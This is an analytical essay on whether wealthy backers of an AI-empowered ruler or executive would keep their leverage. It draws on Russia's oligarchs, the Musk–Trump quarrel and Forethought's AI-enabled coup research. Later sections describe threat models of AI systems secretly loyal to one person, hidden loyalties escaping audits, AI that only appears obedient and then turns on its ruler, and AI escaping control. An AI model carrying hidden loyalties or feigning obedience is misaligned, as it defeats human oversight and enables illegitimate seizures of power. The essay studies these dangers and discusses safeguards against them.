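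**American billionaires did not get their companies from the state.** The Moscow Times' *America's Oligarchs Could Be Even More Powerful Than Russia's*, a 2025 opinion column, points out that their fortunes come from innovative industries in a far more varied economy, and so carry less stigma. Researchers have also classified the world's billionaires by how they got rich. In their figures, published by the Cato Institute, the wealth that billionaires owed to political connections was worth more than 7 percent of GDP in Indonesia in 1996, but never more than 0.15 percent in the United States. Russia also ranked high on this measure, according to the NZ Herald.

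Those figures stop in 2012, and they cover only where fortunes came from. In Russia, even owners who had acquired their companies legitimately had little protection. A president's power over an owner depends more on what the company needs from the government now. According to the same column, Tesla and SpaceX have benefited from tax credits, cheap loans and government contracts, and Palantir, a data company co-founded by Peter Thiel, had early money from the CIA. Chipmakers need export licences, and any company that builds data centres needs permits and electricity.

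**They can go to court.** A ruler can't bind himself to a promise about property without independent judges, as the economist Roger Lagunoff says in an American Economic Association article. American judges have ruled against Trump many times. In 2025 he issued orders against law firms that had employed or represented his opponents. Four firms sued, and federal judges struck down the orders against all four.

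However, nine other law firms made deals with Trump and promised nearly $1 billion in free legal work. Meta paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts in 2021. In August 2025 he demanded that the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel resign. About two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government roughly a tenth of its shares in return for grants that the previous administration had already promised, and the chief executive kept his job. Courts protect owners who are willing to sue, but a company with a lot of government business may find it cheaper to make a deal.

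**Their president can lose power.** Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026, and the constitution bars him from a third term. Owners can therefore support the opposition or wait for him to leave office. But elections also leave them exposed if the opposition wins.

**American backers don't depend on the state for money.** *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes how African governments that controlled bank lending could cut off the opposition's funding by denying credit to businesses that might finance it. An American company can raise billions from private investors without asking the president, whereas Deripaska had to turn to a state bank in 2008. But those investors react immediately to a president's threats, as Musk discovered.

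### The quarrel between Musk and Trump

Musk spent about $290 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, more than any other donor. He then ran the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut federal jobs and spending, until he left at the end of May 2025. Within days he attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill for adding to the national debt.

On 5 June the two men insulted each other all afternoon on the social networks they owned. Musk wrote that Trump would have lost the election without him. Trump suggested saving money by ending Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. He took this back within hours. Tesla's shares fell 14 percent that day, reducing the company's value by about $150 billion.

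Musk was the biggest donor in the country and owned a major social network, but he could not get Trump to change a bill that Trump badly wanted. Trump signed the bill on 4 July, and it ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars. Musk announced a new political party the next day but soon dropped the idea.

But Trump did not carry out his threat either. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. Nobody arrested Musk or took his shares. In November 2025 Trump renominated Jared Isaacman, a Musk ally, to run NASA, after withdrawing his nomination just before the quarrel. In October 2026 Trump gave Musk the National Medal of Science, as Neal reported in *Musk’s Jaw-Dropping Secret Scramble to Save Trump Exposed* (2026).

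Musk had two advantages that Khodorkovsky lacked. The Russian state could take over Yukos's oil wells and keep pumping, but the US government had no quick replacement for SpaceX's rockets and engineers. Trump also could not count on judges to approve a seizure. It is harder to say who came out ahead when Musk and Trump reconciled. Musk probably returned because Trump could hurt his companies, and Trump probably welcomed him because Republicans wanted his money for the midterm elections.

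Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on those elections, more than anyone else, according to *Musk Downplays Support of Republican Candidates After Record Election Spending* (Jeyaretnam, 2026). About $200 million of it went to help Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, who lost. *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand after Republicans' midterm election* (Barrow, 2026) reports that Democrats made Musk, other technology billionaires and AI data centres campaign issues. The Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised tighter regulation and investigations of technology companies' dealings with the administration. This backlash is closer to the danger Müller described than to what happened to Khodorkovsky, and it suggests that American billionaires have more stigma to worry about than the 2025 Moscow Times column indicated.

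The quarrel is only a partial test of the Russian comparison. It lasted a few months, and Trump faced judges and voters he didn't control. It can't show what he would have done without those limits, or if he hadn't needed SpaceX.

Two weeks after the midterms, Musk said he was "not MAGA" (Trump's movement) and felt "pretty foolish" about spending so much. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir and a donor to Trump's new White House ballroom, told *Politico* he had been a Democrat all his life. Similarly, Russian businessmen approached Primakov and Luzhkov in August 1999, when they still thought the opposition might win.

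## Would the backers of an AI-empowered ruler or executive lose their leverage?

Business owners can play a ruler off against his opponents only while the opponents might win, and they can bargain with him only while he needs something from them. Advanced AI might end both his opponents' chances of winning and his need for business owners. Few people who write about AI and power discuss Russia's oligarchs, so most comparisons between the oligarchs and an AI-empowered ruler's backers are inferences rather than published findings.

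### How a small group could seize power with AI

The fullest account of the danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the AI strategy researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse. The paper describes three ways in which one person or a small group could seize power illegitimately by using advanced AI to do work that once needed many human supporters.

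- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could insist that AI systems in the army and civil service obey him. In one scenario, an army rushing to deploy robot soldiers trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could have his AI systems build the next generation to serve him secretly. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until armies and governments were using systems that answered to him.
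- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into computers or plan political strategy.

The plotters would not need to control the whole army. Davidson explained why in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so in a coup most of them try to join the side they expect to win. A general who seizes the radio stations and announces that the army supports him may succeed with a tenth of the troops if the rest are unsure what everyone else will do. Davidson thinks a tenth of a robot army could also be enough if the other robots did nothing.

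Keeping power can be harder than taking it, because the rest of society has to cooperate. Davidson's example is Ghana, where a military government became so unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one. With capable enough AI, he argues, a ruler could replace the people who refused to cooperate.

Forethought warns that a coup leader who began with human supporters could later replace all of them, "including their closest allies, with loyal AI systems". Putin replaced allies too, but he had to find other people he trusted. That took most of his first term, and he then depended on them.

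### How close are present systems?

In April 2025 Davidson and his co-authors wrote that all three dangers required AI far more capable than any that existed then. The systems would have to outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. They would also have to control robots that could fully replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors noted that many researchers and company leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

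AI models have since improved quickly at hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. A May 2026 forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to disrupt important targets during a coup. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

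The same forum post predicted that competitors would soon catch up, which would make it hard for anyone to keep such abilities to himself. In June Anthropic itself released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so the automation that could hide a secret loyalty in an AI system has partly begun. But no major government has handed most of its administration to AI, and robots can't yet replace an army. Anyone attempting a coup in December 2026 would still need human soldiers and officials.

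### What would a ruler still need from his backers?

The table assumes AI as capable as Forethought describes. Its entries are inferences, since nobody appears to have made this comparison for wealthy backers.

| What backers have | Does he need it before the seizure? | Does he need it afterwards? | Could AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | An executive does, a head of state less so | Very little | Yes, by earning it |
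| Media reach | Yes, if he needs public support | Less | Mostly |
| Skilled people | Yes | Less as automation spreads | Yes, though physical work may take longer |
| Computing hardware | Yes | Yes, even more | Not quickly |
| Legitimacy | Yes | It still helps | Partly |
| The threat to defect | He has to take it seriously | Only if defectors can still harm him | It could make the threat harmless |

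AI companies still need investors' money. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. But in one of its scenarios, a company automates its own research and then most other work, and takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment. Its early investors would by then account for a small part of its finances. A head of state could benefit from taxing such companies, much as Putin benefited from oil. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live on natural resources become less accountable to their citizens. A government that lived on AI taxes would presumably also need rich donors and lenders less.

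Berezovsky's power came from a television channel that Yeltsin could not easily replace. Influencing the public used to require broadcasting networks and costly work on the ground, but according to *Polarization by Design* (2025), AI makes precisely targeted persuasion much cheaper. Davidson recalled an experiment on Reddit in which AI-written comments, tailored to individual readers, ranked near the top for persuasiveness. An AI-empowered politician could write his own messages for every voter, but he would still need somewhere to publish them. The owner of a large social network might therefore keep some influence until the politician controlled the network too.

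Musk benefited in his quarrel with Trump because the government needed SpaceX's engineers. AI that could do the engineers' work would make a company like SpaceX much easier to seize.

Computing hardware is the hardest thing on the list to replace. A ruler whose army and ministries ran on AI would need data centres more after seizing power than before, but he would not necessarily need their owner. He could occupy a data centre in his own territory about as easily as an oil field, unless the owner can disable it or it depends on parts from abroad.

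**Legitimacy.** Davidson expects that even a president with a robot army would use only as much force as he needed, because he would benefit if people still saw his leadership as legitimate. Well-known supporters could help with this, particularly in the first days, when people were deciding whether the new ruler would last. AI could write arguments for accepting him, but it couldn't provide a judge's ruling or another government's recognition.

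Before a ruler seizes power, a backer can threaten to fund an opponent, stop paying or tell prosecutors what he knows. Afterwards, the threat to defect works only if he has someone to defect to and can withhold something the ruler would miss.

### How would a president's backers differ from an executive's?

A head of state already has a budget, an army and a legal claim to obedience, so he does not need donors to pay for soldiers. According to Davidson, American law might even allow the military to program robots to follow the president's instructions, although the Constitution's framers plainly meant to limit his control of the armed forces. But a president would still need somebody's AI, so his most important backers would be the owners of AI companies and data centres, in much the same position as the owners of ORT and NTV in 1996.

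In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how these owners might become part of the state. In a scenario he considers extreme and unlikely, governments protect the leading AI companies from spies and exempt them from ordinary rules, and the companies merge with the intelligence agencies and the army. He expects this to give the companies great political power. Russia's history suggests that the ruler could instead take over the partnership once he controls the agencies.

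The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, thinks AI companies could be easier to nationalise than arms manufacturers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) Such companies might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and the public might blame them for destroying jobs. A president could then seize one with public support, as Putin could with companies that most Russians thought their owners had stolen. American law already lets the government make companies give its orders priority. A president's AI backers could lose much of their independence without a coup.

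An executive depends instead on investors, chip suppliers and staff, and he may need to hide his plans from all of them. Davidson found few precedents for companies seizing countries, apart from American fruit companies that arranged coups in poor countries, and he knew of no arms manufacturer that had tried. Arms makers need soldiers to use their weapons, and they would have to conspire with each other because governments buy from several of them. A company that built both the weapons and the AI that operated them would not need the soldiers, and if it were far enough ahead of its competitors, it would not need to conspire with them either.

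Investors in an AI company look safer than Berezovsky, whose influence rested on personal connections that no court would enforce. As shareholders, they may be able to vote out the directors or have the executive dismissed. How well this protects them depends on who holds the votes. Bostrom illustrates one possible structure with three kinds of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a founder held 1 percent of the shares, all of the 1,000-vote kind, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founder would control about 91 percent of the votes.

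A seizure of power could also make the rights worthless, because courts rely on the state to enforce them. If the directors dismissed an executive who already controlled the company's AI systems, its factories and the local police, the dismissal would be legal but they would be unable to remove him. The owners of Yukos, whose award Russia has never paid, could at least sue in countries that Putin didn't rule.

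An investor has the most leverage over an executive while the law still works and the company still needs money. An executive planning a coup would have every reason to hide the plan until that leverage was gone. Many of his backers would have bought shares in a business without ever agreeing to support a seizure of power.

### Why might their leverage disappear?

Dictators rely on a coalition of supporters who can abandon or overthrow them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator would no longer need such a coalition if AI that obeyed him could perform the main functions of the state. He would then resemble the "very strong" ruler in Guriev and Sonin's model. Forethought argues that AI systems could go on pursuing a coup leader's goals indefinitely, so even his decline or death might not restore his backers' leverage.

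A ruler can take away most of his backers' leverage without AI. In Russia, according to The Moscow Times (2026), most members of the elite don't see themselves as independent political actors, and they couldn't change the system without endangering their own privileges. But Putin still needs people to run Rosneft, the prosecutors' offices and the FSB, and these people gained power and property when he subdued the tycoons. Prigozhin could threaten him in 2023 because thousands of armed men followed Prigozhin's orders. If machines did this work and obeyed only the ruler, he could subdue one group of supporters without strengthening another, and nobody could lead a private army towards the capital.

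AI could also weaken the ruler's reasons for keeping his word. Unlike the captains in Myerson's model, robot soldiers would fight without a share of the revenue, and they would fight just as readily after he had cheated someone else.

Sceptics doubt that property rights would protect early investors in AI. They argue that ownership is only an entry in a register, which means something as long as a power strong enough to defend it wants to. The Aztecs had a great deal of gold, but owning it did not help them when the Spanish arrived with better weapons. The sceptics are answering people who expect shares in AI companies to be worth moons or galaxies one day, and who worry about how to divide these fairly. The sceptics are mainly concerned with AI that escapes human control, in which case a ruler and his backers would probably lose everything together, but their argument also applies to a ruler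 who keeps control of the AI.

Defenders of property rights argue that the strong often respect the property of the weak because breaking the rules would unsettle dealings among the strong. A large corporation, for example, will usually pay when it loses a lawsuit to an ordinary person. The argument is a good one where several powers have to deal with one another, but backers would have much less protection under a single ruler with no equals.

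A ruler who controlled the leading AI systems would also have a new way to punish former backers. Carvalho warns that once ordinary business depends on AI, AI companies could coerce people and firms by refusing them access. They could also quietly supply a worse service, which the victim would struggle to prove. Destroying Yukos took years and left a record for judges to examine, but cutting off a company's AI might take an afternoon. The threat would be much weaker if capable AI became cheap enough for firms to run on their own computers, as Carvalho thinks possible.

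### What could backers still threaten to withhold?

The backers' best prospect of keeping their leverage is physical control of the computers. Bostrom wants to encourage people and governments around the world to invest in American AI companies, and he looks for ways to stop the American government from seizing those companies. One is to put data centres in several countries, so that no government could seize them all. Another is to give several countries secret keys, which each would use to send regular messages to the data centres. The data centres would stop working if too few messages arrived.

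For example, nine countries could each hold a key to data centres that need messages from at least four of them to operate. If five countries withheld their messages, four would still arrive and the computers would keep running. If any six did, only three would arrive and the computers would stop.

This would give the key holders leverage, because they could withhold something the ruler needed every day. But Bostrom's keys belong to governments, so private investors would benefit only if a government took their side. The ruler's engineers might also find a way to remove the switches, or he might build new data centres without them. The arrangement would deter him most early on, when losing a few weeks of computing could ruin his plans.

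Bostrom also hopes that wide share ownership would protect the companies, because rich and influential shareholders would oppose a seizure that cost them money. He compares this to multinationals partnering with prominent local families in countries with weak courts. The Yukos case is discouraging, because Sibneft's owners dropped their merger with Yukos soon after Khodorkovsky's arrest.

Forethought does not expect full automation to happen overnight. A plotter might seize power with a partly automated army years before machines could maintain power stations, make chips and run hospitals. Until then he would still need people to do this work, and owners who could organise them might be able to bargain. The owners' leverage would shrink as automation advanced, so he might break a promise made under pressure once the pressure eased. The workers would also hold some of the leverage, and they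 might not want to help the owners.

**Rival suppliers.** A ruler who could buy AI from only one company would depend on it, and its rivals could help his opponents. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through APIs. Having three suppliers instead of one is better for a ruler's opponents, but he could also play the companies off against each other, as Putin did with the tycoons. Forethought recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects, so that no single company could corrupt every system. This would protect the public from a company executive, but it would do less to protect the companies from a president who controlled all the contracts.

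Foreign governments could shelter a backer, seize a ruler's assets abroad or refuse to sell him chips. But asylum and foreign courts did not restore any of the Russian exiles' influence in Moscow. Foreign governments might resist an AI-empowered ruler more strongly if he threatened them as well. Forethought worries, however, that one country could gain such a lead that whoever seized power there could dominate the rest of the world.

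### Could the AI refuse?

Human soldiers sometimes disobey illegal orders, and AI systems might do the same if their makers trained them to. Forethought recommends that companies publish rules requiring their systems to follow the law, refuse to insert secret loyalties and alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Companies have begun to write such rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

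An executive who wanted to change such rules secretly would have to replace or deceive the staff who train the systems, keep the change hidden for months and hope that nobody told the government. This would be much easier once AI did the training itself. A president could try to change the rules openly by arguing that the army's machines must obey their commander. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks that some, such as terms written into government contracts, would be hard for him to change alone.

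AI might also disobey without anyone having intended it to. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they won't be able to control it reliably and it will leave them with many unemployed, angry citizens. If so, a ruler who had planned to dispense with people might have to keep some of them, though more likely soldiers, engineers and police than investors. A system that only appeared obedient could also help him take power and then remove him, which would do little for his backers.

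### Could they write their protection into the machines?

Nobody in Russia could hold Putin to his promises. Backers of an AI-enabled seizure of power could, in principle, do better by making the AI itself enforce the bargain. Forethought suggests that large groups of autonomous weapons should need approval from several people, perhaps with a judge able to veto unlawful orders, and proposes an off-switch that does not rely on the AI's own judgement. These safeguards are meant to prevent coups, but plotters could use similar ones to protect themselves from their leader. If every important order needed approval from four of five partners, the leader could not use the weapons against one partner without persuading the other three.

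That would be much stronger protection than the quarterly meetings Putin offered the tycoons. It would also make the backers a ruling committee, which a leader who hoped to rule alone would have reason to avoid. The members would still have to fear one another, because any four could agree to rob the fifth. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's work on coalitions suggests they would be safe only if each expected to be the next victim after helping to rob a partner.

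The partners would also have to know that the controls were genuine. An auditor may fail to find a secret loyalty if the company's own AI is far more capable than his tools. Berezovsky could read the documents that gave him authority to vote other investors' shares in ORT, but a backer who relied on a key to an AI system would have to trust whoever had built the controls, who might well be the man he was trying to restrain.

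### Might they stay rich anyway?

Abramovich and Potanin stayed very rich under Putin, and an AI-empowered ruler could find it even easier to be generous. Bostrom gives the extreme example of one person who ends up owning 1,000 galaxies. If that person gave away 0.1 percent of them, everyone now alive could have ten solar systems. A ruler who controlled a vastly larger economy could make his backers richer than they had ever been while giving up very little.

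It matters whether the executive owes his backers a fixed sum or a share. Suppose a backer owns a tenth of a company worth $1 trillion, and the company is worth $100 trillion after its executive takes power. Paying the backer $100 billion, the original value of his stake, would cost a thousandth of the company. Honouring his shares would cost $10 trillion. The executive might willingly pay the $100 billion but refuse to honour the shares, which would leave the backer as rich as before but with a hundredth of what he was legally due.

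Whether a ruler would pay even the smaller amount depends partly on his character. He might pay out of gratitude, or to show others that he rewards loyalty, though the second motive would be weak if he needed no more allies. Carvalho is more optimistic about how the rich would fare. He treats the owners of capital and the holders of political power as a single elite, and imagines them trading important resources among themselves while everyone else loses out. Russia's seizures from loyal owners since 2022 give reason to doubt that such an elite would stay united.

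Even a backer who received everything he was owed could still depend on the ruler, because he would have a great fortune and no way to defend it. Potanin's career shows that a backer can keep his wealth and lose his leverage even without AI.

### Would backers see the danger in time?

Forethought hopes that self-interest will make powerful people oppose such seizures. Nobody knows today who would be in a position to seize power, so everyone, including the very powerful, would gain from rules that prevented it. A commenter on a forum post titled *AI-enabled coups* similarly argued that any particular ally hoping to be on the winning side has a tiny chance, because only one person or a small, tight group can win.

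American business leaders have also had direct warnings. *The Disposable Oligarchs*, an essay by Christopher Hartwell and Tricia Olsen, is subtitled "Why Wealthy Elites Come to Regret Their Bargains With Authoritarians", according to ZHAW, Hartwell's university in Switzerland. The University of Minnesota's *Tricia Olsen Co-Authors Article on Oligarchs in Politics* (2026) reports that Hartwell and Olsen want business leaders to help pull the United States back towards democracy.

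Warnings did not stop the oligarchs from backing Putin, and Berezovsky ignored even one from Putin himself. The tycoons who helped Putin were more afraid of Primakov and Luzhkov, and Berezovsky expected Putin to stay dependent. Other donors probably thought they could come to terms with whoever won. This turned out well for Abramovich, so it wasn't foolish for each man to hope that someone else would be the victim.

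Fear of a worse ruler could also lead backers to help an AI-empowered leader even if they foresee losing by it. In an invented example, a backer expects to keep 80 if nobody seizes power and 30 if he helps a friendly leader seize it, so he should refuse. But if he believes there is a 70 percent chance that a hostile group will seize power and leave him nothing if the friendly leader holds back, refusing is worth only 24 to him on average. He therefore helps, although he expects to lose most of what he has. The comments on the same forum post describe leaders who respond to the danger of a coup by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies, which would give their rivals reason to do the same.

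Backers might also have less warning than the oligarchs did. Berezovsky could watch Putin's popularity grow, even if he drew the wrong conclusion from it. An executive could make his company's AI systems secretly loyal to him without telling anyone. Power could also concentrate slowly, without a plot. Hadshar emphasised these gradual routes in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi. If she is right, there may be no single moment when an investor has to decide whether to support a tyrant. One remedy she favours is to give several branches of government access to the best AI.

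Investors who foresee losing their leverage would therefore have to act earlier, when they decide whether to fund a company and on what terms. They could ask for independent directors, outside audits for secret loyalties and limits on what any one executive can order the AI systems to do. Companies that need hundreds of billions of dollars have reason to agree. But these protections take time and money, and if only one investor insists on them, that investor may lose the deal to another.
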